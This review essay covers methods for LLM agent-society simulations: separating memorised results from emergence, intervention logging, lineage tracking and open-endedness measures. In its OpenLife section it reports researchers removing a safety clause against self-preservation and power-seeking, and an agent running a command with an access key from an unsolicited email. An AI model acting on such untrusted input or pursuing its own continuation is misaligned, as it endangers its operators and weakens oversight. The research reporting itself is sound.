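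Project Sid, a 2024 experiment by the company Altera, placed hundreds of language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. The experimenters made some agents priests of Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion, and gave them the goal of converting others. Other agents then began to use the religion's vocabulary. People often cite the experiment as a case in which agents developed a religion, but it is evidence only about how a doctrine spreads when some agents are assigned to promote it.

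Even the spread of a religion is hard to interpret when its doctrine is already in the model's training data. An agent that encounters the word "Pastafarian" once can fill in the rest from that data. A religion invented for the experiment would be a better test, because an agent that could recite its third commandment must have learned it inside the simulation. The commandment would work somewhat like a tracer token, but less reliably. Tracer tokens are passed on by exact copying, whereas a language model reads a message and writes a new one, so a detail can disappear at any step even when the idea survives.

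### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* examines how often researchers build the expected result into a simulation. The 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers and checks each study against six principles, whose initials form the name. The table gives the share of studies that met each principle, excluding studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
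|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data from people | 36.1% |

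Overall, 91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 met all six. A study's findings can still be correct if it breaks a principle. The principles are for studies that draw conclusions about human society, and realism matters little in a study of AI agents for their own sake.

The ten studies of open-ended agent societies had different results from the rest. Of those with enough information to judge, 87.5 per cent met the unawareness principle, but only 37.5 per cent met minimal control. Among studies of strategic games, just 17.3 per cent met unawareness. With so few open-ended studies the percentages are rough, but the pattern makes sense. A simulated town resembles no particular famous experiment, so the model has less to recognise, while a long prompt full of roles and rules gives the researcher many opportunities to suggest the outcome. Suggestive prompts are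 the easier problem to fix, because researchers can edit a prompt much more easily than they can remove a memory from a trained model.

The researchers also reran five published experiments with the suspected flaws removed. One was a simulation of 30 agents in which the original study attributed the spread of fake news to the agents' confirmation bias, but the prompt had told the agents to show this bias. When the researchers deleted the instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent, so the instruction accounted for much of the effect.

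Another experiment tested whether three agents adjusting their friendships would reach what the psychologist Fritz Heider called balance, where for example two friends share an enemy. The original prompt listed who liked whom. Agents sometimes cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, unusually direct evidence of recall. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, balanced outcomes fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. But the new version also gave the agents personalities and used a program to judge from their words whether they liked each other, so recall may not explain the whole difference.

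The other three reruns gave mixed results, so removing contamination does not always make a finding disappear. In a game of telephone, messages lost their meaning faster once the prompt no longer asked agents to pass them on accurately. Agents followed the majority less often when they had to infer its opinion from a discussion. The fifth simulation, in which agents chose friends, came closer to data from real social networks after the changes.

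To test the unawareness principle, the researchers asked six current models to read each study's instructions and state its purpose. The models succeeded in 65.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.8 per cent for older models in a pilot review of 39 papers. The researchers conclude that the problem is getting worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of studies. Also, a model that can identify an experiment when asked does not necessarily use that knowledge when taking part in one.

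### The naming-game dispute

That last point is central to a dispute about one of the best-known experiments with language-model populations. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. The usual population had 24 agents. At each step, the software picked two at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent was shown only its own last five games and was not told that it belonged to a population.

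With all four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested, the whole population came to use the same letter as a convention. This also happened in populations of up to 200 agents. More surprisingly, some letters became the convention much more often than others, even when agents had no detectable preference for them at the start. The researchers call this collective bias.

In a version of the game with two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The bias appeared in the agent's third game. After failing twice, first by playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped throughout this history, an unbiased agent would choose Q just as often, but this one chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Testing agents one at a time with empty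 memories would not have revealed this bias.

The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many were needed to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. In populations of Llama 3.1, a convention on the weaker letter collapsed without any such agents.

#### The objection

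Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the simulation's code reduces a pair's list of words to the word that last matched, so agreement follows almost automatically. They also objected that the naming game appears in the scientific literature, so the models may be reproducing a published result from their training data.

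To test the second objection, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any theory in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer cannot distinguish agents that develop a convention from agents that reproduce what their training data contained about conventions.

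#### The reply

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer the first objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, arguing that the rule works only within a pair. Different pairs agree on different letters at first, so something else must bring the whole population to one letter.

When asked whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. An agent that believes this should keep the first letter that works, which would prevent the population from agreeing on a letter. However, the prompt describes a game between two players, so the answers mainly show that the models read it correctly.

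Their other arguments are better. If the agents were acting out a story that ends in agreement, a few stubborn agents should not be able to overturn that agreement. A memorised result also does not explain why Llama 3.1 abandons one letter but not the other.

#### What each side establishes

Barrie and Törnberg show that the models can describe coordination games and how they tend to end. So when a population reaches some convention, that is weak evidence that its agents discovered anything. This matters most for claims that language models resemble people, since the resemblance could come from training on text about people.

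The details of the experiment are much harder to explain by recall of the training data. Experiments with people suggest that a determined minority can change a group's convention once it makes up about 25 per cent of the group. Agents reproducing that result should have switched at about the same point, but the threshold varied greatly between models.

The advice the models gave Barrie and Törnberg would not produce agreement by itself either. In their second game, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time. Suppose they always did both and looked only at their last game. When an agent with Q met an agent with M, both would fail and switch, leaving one Q and one M as before, so the population's totals would never change. Agreement must come from the exceptions and from how agents respond to longer, mixed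 histories, and no textbook describes either for Llama 3.1.

Recall and emergence can also occur together. Each agent could be using remembered advice while the population's choice of letter still emerged from who met whom. The evidence for emergence in this sense is good, but the evidence that these agents form conventions for the same reasons as people is weak.

### A fixed schedule of offers

Changing the game so that the famous result is no longer the best choice is a better test than asking models what they recognise, because it shows how they use that knowledge. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with twelve fairly small open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*.

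One of the games was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of 100 points to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares. If the responder refuses, both normally get nothing. People often refuse offers below about a third, although accepting would earn them more. In the altered version, a responder who refuses gets 40 points. A responder trying to get the most points should then refuse anything below 40, while one who copies the human result should refuse only offers below about 30.

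These two strategies differ only when the offer is between 30 and 40. In the original set-up, the same model played both roles. Seven of nine models never made an offer in this range, so their games could not distinguish memory from calculation. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, including 33 and 37. Each responder faced every offer many times, with both the usual and the altered payoffs.

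| Change in the lowest offer a model would accept | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the altered payoffs require | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| No clear limit with the altered payoffs | 3 |
| A limit appeared only with the altered payoffs, near the human value | 1 |

The successful model was the only one in the study trained specifically for reasoning. It refused more than 95 per cent of offers of up to 37 and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, taking 10 points when it could have had 40.

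Qwen3-32B, the model in the last row, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human limit. This may be right, but the model had no such limit in the ordinary game, where a memory of the human result should have been most useful. It might have miscalculated instead.

Clearer evidence of recall comes from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. In the usual game, players often defect in the last round because their partner can no longer retaliate. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds, although defecting gained it nothing.

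#### The control that changed the explanation

Bin Tareaf also ran the naming game, and with six models the agents agreed almost immediately. In the five runs with full surviving records, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Random choices would match one time in ten. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one.

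The transcripts suggested another explanation. Every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and the software recorded the first name whenever a reply was unreadable. Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The same five models still agreed, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the minimum for the software to detect a convention. Another model agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. The models could negotiate a convention, but the shared list had let them agree without negotiating.

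The models that had agreed at once still settled on the same names after the shuffle. Bin Tareaf therefore concludes that the agents share a preference for certain names, in addition to any effect of the list. Such a preference need not come from remembering an experiment, since copies of one model are likely to favour the same letter whether or not they have read about naming games. In the experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, agents with the full alphabet always agreed on A, which they already preferred individually. The researchers had shuffled the letters for every agent at every interaction, so a shared list order cannot explain their results.

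The new control changed both the order of the names and the treatment of unreadable replies at once, and it had only three runs per model. It still illustrates why a surprising mechanism needs its own test. The study already included many variations in wording and layout, but none would have revealed this mistake.

### Separating recall from interaction

Researchers who want to exclude recall can disguise a familiar game, change its payoffs or invent a new one. Disguise is the easiest of these. *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) avoided phrases such as "price war" that might reveal what a simulation was about. In one of its games, 24 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won a dollar. Several agents could win together by choosing the same number. Their choices became more alike with more rounds of discussion. When the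 prompt told them to cooperate, all of them chose the same number after one round, so the instruction had more effect than discussion alone.

Removing the name of this game does not hide it well, because the rule about two-thirds of the average is itself famous. Barrie and Törnberg make the same point about replacing words with unusual symbols, which leaves the structure unchanged. Disguising the game is still an easy way to check whether its wording affects the results.

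Changing the payoffs is more informative because a model that recalls the familiar result would then choose a different action from one that follows the incentives. When a model does neither, as several of Bin Tareaf's did, its behavior is hard to interpret, so researchers should check separately that it can work out which action has the higher payoff. Inventing a game avoids the familiar result altogether, but Barrie and Törnberg point out that researchers must also be able to learn something worthwhile from the new game. They doubt that the problem has a general solution without control over the training data.

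An experimenter can change whether a familiar institution is useful in a simulated town, even though the town has no payoff table. Suppose agents in a town with scarce food introduce money. The experimenter could then run a second town where every good is free and unlimited. If the agents introduce money there too, they are probably imitating stories about towns. If they introduce it only where they need to trade, they are at least responding to their situation, even if the idea of money came from their training data.

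Researchers could also ask the model, before any run, to predict how the town will develop, and compare many such predictions with the actual histories. If nearly every prediction includes an election, an election in the town is weak evidence that the agents' interactions produced it. An unexpected alliance that branch runs trace to one broken promise is much stronger evidence of interaction.

### Claims about deployed models

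Recall of training data may not be contamination if the aim is to predict what an AI system will do. A language model's training on text about governments is an outside influence in a study of how people form governments, but it is part of the mechanism in a study of how the model itself behaves in a group, because the deployed system will have the same training. For example, price fixing by a company's purchasing agents is still a problem for the company even if the agents learned it from text about cartels.

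*The PIMMUR Principles* makes a similar distinction. It applies its standards to claims about people and to claims that human social behaviour arises spontaneously in AI, and treats describing AI societies for their own sake as a separate aim. Flint Ashery and colleagues also present their agents as a subject in their own right, not as substitutes for people.

Recall still affects how far a result will generalise. An agent that betrays its partner because the game looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma may not do so when the same incentives appear in a supply contract, in which case the experiment would exaggerate the risk of betrayal. The experiment could also understate that risk if the agent cooperates because its training data usually shows characters in such experiments learning to cooperate. Testing the same incentives in settings that resemble the intended use would help reduce both errors.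 Evaluation awareness can cause a similar gap between test and use even when the model recognises no particular experiment.

The reason for a behaviour also matters to anyone who wants to prevent it. If agents defect in the last round because it gives them a higher payoff, changing the payoffs might be enough to stop them. If they defect because they recall from their training data that players do, this will not work, as with Qwen3-32B. A developer would then have to change the training or keep the agents from knowing which round is last.

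Prompts need to be treated separately from training data because the effects of training remain wherever a company deploys the model, whereas an experimenter's instruction to preach or to show confirmation bias does not. A study that uses such an instruction can show what would happen if an operator gave the same one, which is useful to know when people outside the company can configure the system. To learn what the agents do without the instruction, researchers have to remove it and rerun the simulation.

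## Recording interventions and ancestry

A researcher who wants to remove an instruction and rerun a simulation must first know what the instructions were and who changed them. Three records make this possible. A specification, written before the run, describes the world in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. An intervention log records, with timestamps, everything people did to the world before and during the run. A lineage is the chain of ancestors of an organism, text or norm, and it lets a researcher trace an outcome back through them.

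### Avida's files and the evolution of EQU

Avida's users describe an experiment in a few text files. One holds the general settings. When starting a run, a user can override these settings, choose the random seed or load a saved population, according to the manual page, *avida(1) Auto-adaptive genetic system for Artificial Life research*. Another file sets the rewards. In a class exercise, *hw6 The evolutionary origin of complex features*, one line of this file gives organisms a reward of 2² for a logic task and lets them perform it once in their lives. An events file controls which data the program records. Kenyon College's *Data Recording* warns students that Avida can write an enormous amount of data to disk, so they must decide beforehand what they will need.

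Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used such records to study how evolution produces a function that needs many parts working together. To perform their example function, EQU (short for "equals"), an organism must read two 32-bit strings and output a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logic instruction is nand, and EQU takes at least five nand operations, more than any of the other eight rewarded functions. The simplest functions doubled an organism's energy supply, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

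Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the nine functions. Fifty populations evolved with identical settings but different random seeds for about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. EQU evolved in 23 of them.

In one of the 23, the team traced the most common final organism's line of descent back to the ancestor. The line had 344 steps, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of the steps up to that point, 45 increased fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 reduced it.

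The mutation at step 110 was one of the most harmful. It destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. But the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. The researchers couldn't tell from the lineage whether the harmful mutation had helped produce EQU or had merely come first, so they reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU, and the organism lost the function. They did the same in four other populations where a harmful mutation came just before EQU, and EQU also disappeared in two of them.

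The researchers then ran a knockout experiment on the same organism. They replaced each of its 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 cases EQU stopped working. The organism also needed 22 of those 35 instructions for simpler functions. A single mutation had completed EQU, but most of the instructions EQU depended on were already present and used for other functions.

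Knockouts can miss parts that have a backup. In another population, EQU seemed to need only 17 instructions, although the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19. The evolved program was partly redundant, so removing one instruction at a time did not reveal everything it used.

A lineage also covers only one history. To test whether evolution generally needs the simpler functions, Lenski and colleagues ran another fifty populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, even though they tried more genotypes on average than the first fifty (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Removing the reward for any one or two of the simpler functions mattered much less, with EQU still evolving in 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent), compared with 46 per cent when every function earned a reward. Evolution therefore needed some simpler functions to build on, but it did not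 depend on any particular one.

### Specifications for agent societies

An Avida organism's program fully describes its behaviour. A language-model agent's behaviour also depends on how the harness assembles each prompt and turns the reply into an action, and papers often describe these steps only vaguely.

ODD (overview, design concepts, details) is a standard template for describing conventional agent-based models. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adds five blocks to it, covering the agent's memory and available actions, its persona, the language model and its settings, each call to the language model, and validation. The block on calls is the most detailed, with 15 items for every place where the simulation calls a language model. These include the fixed text, the order of the parts, how much history the agent sees, how the program extracts an answer, and what happens when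 it can't find one.

To see whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues with a different model. They ran a baseline version and seven variants, each with one design choice changed, 20 times each. The original prompt casts the model as an outside observer who predicts what Player 1 will do. When Downes and colleagues instead told the model that it was the player, all 20 populations settled on the letter M, compared with 7 of 20 in the baseline, and did so three times as fast. The other six variants settled on M in 30 to 55 per cent of runs, which is within the range of chance.

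The original paper states the observer instruction, but it is easy to overlook, and someone rebuilding "a naming game" would naturally address the agents as players. The specification also doesn't explain why the instruction matters. In tests of single agents after two failed games, those addressed as players leaned towards Q, the letter their populations never chose.

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that 77 per cent of the details about building the main prompt and handling the reply were at least partly missing. No paper described its main call completely. Only one person scored the papers, so the percentage is rough. Nobody has yet tested whether a completed ODD+LLM form helps people rebuild simulations more accurately.

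*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine (which decides who acts when) and evaluation, so that a researcher can replace one part and leave the others alone. A study file records the question, hypotheses, predictions, and what each comparison holds fixed. The paper's program, SiliSocS, saves the final configuration, random seeds, event logs and agents' actions for every run, and links them to the hypothesis that the run was meant to test.

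One study examined why simulated social media posts sound alike. GPT-4o wrote more varied posts than the smaller GPT-4o mini, while changing the temperature had little effect. Rewording the prompt that asks for an action changed the variety between agents even more than changing the model did, so comparing only the two models would have missed the larger effect.

ODD+LLM is better at exposing small decisions that a programmer makes without thinking, such as what to do with an unreadable reply. EASE is better at recording why somebody made a run and ensuring that the description matches what the computer did. Researchers could use both, since a configuration file can include the ODD+LLM items. But both mainly describe the experiment as planned, and a world that runs for months will need unplanned repairs.

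### Geb's floor of twenty organisms

Channon disclosed that he set a minimum population of twenty organisms for the twenty Geb runs in *Passing the ALife test*. In a few long trial runs, the population had fallen to a single organism, which could not reproduce because every child in Geb has two parents. This intervention changes how readers should interpret the results.

The floor keeps organisms alive, but if a population stays at the minimum for long, many organisms reproduce while selection is effectively random, and useful traits disappear. This happened in two of the twenty runs, and their measures of evolutionary activity collapsed. A reader who didn't know about the floor might conclude that populations in Geb never die out, or look for a biological reason why evolution stalled in two runs whose populations appeared to be surviving.

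Channon reported the population floor, the reason for it and the number of runs affected, which is enough to avoid both mistakes. An ideal log would also list every step at which a population was at the floor, since even a short time there might remove some adaptations from a run that otherwise looks normal. The log would start with the trial runs, because they revealed the problem that led him to add the floor.

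### What to log in an agent society

On Moltbook, researchers had to guess from the timing of posts whether a person was behind them. In a laboratory, the operators know when people intervene and only have to write it down. The table lists what an intervention log should contain and the mistake each record helps prevent.

| Record | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every model, including any that summarise or label text | A provider's update looks like a change in the society |
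| Full prompts, with the date of every change | An instruction looks like an agent's initiative |
| Sampling settings, seeds and the rule for unreadable replies | A default choice looks like a convention |
| Every external input, as the agent received it | An idea from a website looks original |
| Crashes, timeouts and restarts | An agent that lost its memory looks fickle |
| Deleted posts, blocked messages and replies stopped by a filter | A moderated world looks peaceful |
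| Operators' messages, with their recipients | Obedience looks like agreement |

A single entry might look like this, for an invented town of ten agents:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| World and run | Market town, replicate 4 |
| Time | Day 9, 14:20 in the simulation; 3 March 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Proposed by | Agent 7, who reported the fault in the town chat |
| Carried out by | Operator B |
| Action | Paused the world for 31 minutes, repaired the search tool, sent one message |
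| Reason | Searches had returned empty pages since 13:55, and two agents had accused the librarian of censorship |
| Exact message | "The search tool was broken. It works again now." |
| Recipients | All ten agents |
| Model and settings | Same local model file as at the start (checksum 7f3a), temperature 0.7, no change |
| Prompts | Version 12, no change |
| Saved states | 4-091 before the pause, 4-092 after the message |
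| Possible effect | May end the quarrel about censorship |

If the agents made peace that afternoon, a reader could find an obvious explanation in the entry. Researchers could test that explanation by branching runs from the saved states, with and without the operator's message.

Computers can also disturb a run. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) tested software in which many processors work without waiting for one another. Some communication measurements were extremely poor, and the worst all involved one machine. Leaving that machine out of a further test removed the most extreme values but did not change typical performance. The researchers could trace the problem to that machine because they had recorded which machine produced each measurement.

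The paper also warns that such systems can disadvantage solutions that take longer to evaluate. An agent society could have the same bias if its agents act as soon as their replies are ready. An agent that runs on a slow server or reasons at length would get fewer turns and might look passive. A log of response times and failed calls would reveal the bias.

### OpenLife's open world

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a society of six agents that could not be isolated from the outside world. For about twelve weeks, the agents used the real internet, where they published essays, composed music, sent emails and talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. Each agent's calls to the model used up its budget, and the agent died when the budget ran out. The researchers kept the agents' session logs, memory files, chat messages, budgets and a history of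 changes to the code. They also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and kept adding to the software, often at an agent's request.

The most important intervention came in late April, when the researchers removed a safety clause from the agents' instructions. The clause had told the agents to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation or power. The researchers also removed a habit of staying silent when idle, told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world, and relabelled the speakers in the transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Afterwards, the agents started far more activity on their own.

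Masumori and colleagues say that these changes plausibly caused much of the shift, and that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the new framing from emergence. Their dated records reveal this problem, but several changes came too close together for the records to resolve it. It would have been more informative to change one agent's instructions at a time, in random order and on dates fixed beforehand. If each agent became more active soon after its own date, the new instructions would be the likely cause, although agents whose instructions changed early could still have made the others more active.

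The measure of spontaneity also depends on how busy the chat is. A Discord message counted as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. From 9 May, the researchers gave each agent an allowance of $15 a day, and the total number of messages fell while the spontaneous share stayed high. In a quieter chat, a larger share of messages will follow a 15-minute gap even if the agents have no more initiative than before.

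Operators of an open-world simulation cannot log everything that happens on the internet, but they can store every web page, email and message as an agent received it, because they control the harness that assembles the agent's prompt. An outside event can affect what the agent writes only by changing that prompt or the model. The model is harder to identify exactly when a company hosts it, as was the case for five of the six agents.

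Such records would be enough to study single decisions. One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. With the stored prompt, a researcher could repeat that decision many times in a sealed copy of liv's computer, with and without signs that the sender was a stranger. The researcher could not restart the whole world, because the people the agents wrote to would remember the first run.

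The reasons for outside events also remain unknown. Around day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by the agent sami, the first money any of the agents had earned independently. A log can record the payment and the text of the book, but not whether the buyer wanted to read the essays or was curious about the experiment.

### Recorded and inferred ancestry

Lenski and colleagues could identify every ancestor of their final organism because the software had recorded the births. Complete records are harder to keep when a simulated world runs on hundreds of thousands of processors. The software normally deletes extinct lineages to save memory, but to confirm that a lineage is extinct, it must check every processor where descendants might live. A single lost message between processors can also leave a gap in the ancestry tree.

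Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models*, explain an alternative called hereditary stratigraphy. It stores evidence of ancestry in the organisms themselves:

1. Every newborn inherits its parent's list of random numbers, called fingerprints, and adds a new one at the end.
2. The fingerprints have no effect on behaviour or survival.
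3. To save space, the program discards some older fingerprints by a fixed rule, so that organisms of the same generation keep the same positions.
4. After the run, the researcher compares the lists. Two organisms probably shared an ancestor for as long as their lists agree, and the first difference proves that their lineages had separated by then.

Suppose that one organism carries 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and another carries 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Their lineages had split by the fourth position, and the match in the fifth is a coincidence. The third could be a coincidence as well, in which case the split happened earlier than it seems. If each fingerprint has *b* bits, two unrelated ones match with probability 1/2^*b*, and the expected number of false matches between the real split and the first visible difference is

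1/(2^*b* − 1).

That is one false match for one-bit fingerprints and about 0.004 for eight-bit fingerprints. But larger fingerprints use more memory, so the organism can keep fewer of them, and each gap in the list makes the date of a split less precise. In *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024), genomes kept 68 fingerprints at the coarsest resolution and 1,239 at the finest.

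*A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to simulations on a chip with 850,000 processors. Each organism carried 64 one-bit fingerprints, eight bytes in total. From samples of a billion genomes, the researchers built two family trees, in 2.6 and 2.9 hours. Their program is much faster than the previous one and gives equivalent trees, but it can't recover information that the organisms have discarded.

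Studies of agent societies need a similar distinction between what was recorded and what was inferred later. When an agent writes a new rule, its harness can record which messages and memories were in the prompt. This record shows everything the agent had just read, but not what influenced it, since the agent may have ignored all of it and taken the rule from its training data. Similarity between two rules is even weaker evidence of a connection, because two agents running on the same model may write similar rules without any contact. *TerraLingua* inferred the ancestry of its texts afterwards.

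Recording what each agent read makes the inference much safer, because it rules out every text that the agent never saw. The harness could give each text an identifier that agents can't see, and attach to every new text the identifiers of everything in its author's prompt. A researcher could then test the remaining candidates much as Lenski and colleagues tested instructions, by deleting one message from the saved prompt and generating the reply many times with and without it. If the rule becomes much rarer without the message, the message probably helped to produce it. Redundancy is a problem here too, because an agent that has read the same proposal in three messages may still write the rule when any one of them is missing. The researcher would have to remove all three together.

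### Testing a proposed cause

Researchers can use a log to identify a possible cause, such as the removal of OpenLife's safety clause. To test it, they need matched runs that differ only in that factor.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, removed parts of a simulated society in this way. In each of 20 rounds, twelve agents in groups of four received ten credits each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally within the group, so each credit contributed cost its owner 0.6 credits but benefited the group as a whole. In the full version, agents discussed their plans before contributing, and well-regarded agents had a better chance of choosing their partners. After each round, every agent also reported privately what it thought others typically gave and what they ought to give. Other versions left out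 the discussion, the choice of partners or both, and one also left out the private reports. The researchers ran each version ten times with each of four older, fairly small models.

Only the questions increased contributions with all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 credits. Discussion did not increase them consistently, but it brought the agents' expectations closer together. By the last three rounds, their estimates of the typical contribution had a standard deviation of about 0.10 with discussion and 0.32 without it. Two societies could therefore contribute similar amounts but differ in how much their members agreed about what was normal.

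Muralidharan and colleagues surveyed agents during a run, and the agents' answers went into their later prompts. The researchers acknowledge that this made the survey an intervention as well as a measurement. A log should include every such survey.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added possible causes instead of removing them. Their method, RePair, expresses a cause as one sentence in every agent's profile. Before testing a sentence, the researchers register whether they expect it to raise or lower a particular outcome *Y*. They then compare each run with a baseline that has the same model, background text and starting conditions but lacks the sentence. For pair *i*, the effect is

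δ*ᵢ* = σ(*Yᵢ* with the sentence − *Yᵢ* without it),

where σ is 1 if they predicted a rise and −1 if they predicted a fall. A positive average therefore supports the prediction. Dividing the average by the standard deviation of the δ*ᵢ* shows how consistent the effect is.

Their largest experiment used a similar contribution game, in which players could also pay to punish one another. It covered 268 combinations of model and wording, using four models and 26 wordings of each sentence. Without any added sentence, agents contributed something in 84.8 per cent of their decisions.

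| Idea in the added sentence | Predicted effect | Change in share of decisions to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Take whatever leaves you with the most credits | Lower | −78.6 points |
| You will not meet these people again | Lower | −11.5 points |
| Give about what you expect others to give | Higher | +12.0 points |
| You dislike ending up with less than others | Higher | +0.4 points |
| You will pay to make a point | Higher | −2.7 points |

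The instruction to take the most credits worked in all 26 wordings. The dislike of ending up with less had almost no effect on average, but half of its wordings pushed contributions in the wrong direction. Moving the sentence about matching others' contributions from the end of the profile to near the beginning removed about two thirds of its effect.

The records of individual actions explain some of these results. Agents given the sentence about being willing to pay to make a point followed it, punishing 15.6 more times per run than the baseline of 6.7. But their punishment didn't make others contribute more often, although the theory behind the sentence predicts that it would.

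In another of the four worlds, Liu and colleagues studied whether generosity spreads from person to person. Sixteen agents played in groups of four, changed groups after every period and saw what their previous group had given. A sentence telling agents that they tend to do what people around them do raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits. The increase was already there in the first period, before anyone had seen what others gave, so imitation cannot have started it, though it may have contributed later. To test this, a researcher could keep the sentence and show the agents contributions from an unrelated group.

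## Measuring open-endedness

A reader with a complete log of the texts written by an agent society still has to decide whether the society was producing new kinds of things at the end of the run or only variations on old ones. Artificial life researchers have tried to answer the same question about digital worlds with statistics since the 1990s. They always start by choosing a component, the unit whose appearance and persistence they count, such as a gene, a genotype or a text.

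### Activity statistics

Bedau and colleagues started from the idea that an innovation matters if it persists. They gave each component a counter that goes up by one in every step in which the component exists, and called the number on the counter the component's activity. For a genotype in Echo, activity is simply age. They then calculated four numbers at each step:

- Diversity, *D*, is the number of components present.
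- Total activity is the sum of the activities of those components.
- Mean activity is total activity divided by *D*.
- New activity is the sum of all activities between two limits, *a*₀ and *a*₁, divided by *D*.

The lower limit excludes components that may have lasted this long only by chance, and the upper limit excludes those that have existed too long to count as new.

Suppose a world has three components and runs for five steps. Component A exists throughout, B exists only at steps 2 and 3, and C appears at step 3 and stays. Let *a*₀ be 2 and *a*₁ be 3.

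| Step | Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

At step 5, A and C have a total activity of 8 and a mean of 4. Only C lies within the limits, so new activity is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. If nothing else happened, the mean would still rise by one at every step because A and C would keep getting older, but new activity would fall to zero at step 6, when C passes the upper limit. A researcher therefore needs both numbers to distinguish a world that is still producing something new from one that has stopped changing.

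In practice, researchers can use the neutral shadow to help set the limits. In one pair of runs, Bedau and colleagues found that activities above about 210,000 made up a larger share of the total in Echo than in its shadow, and lower activities made up a smaller share. They set the limits on either side of that point, at 170,000 and 250,000.

### Three classes of dynamics

Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes by their long-term behaviour, after subtracting whatever activity also appeared in the shadow.

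| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows, Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

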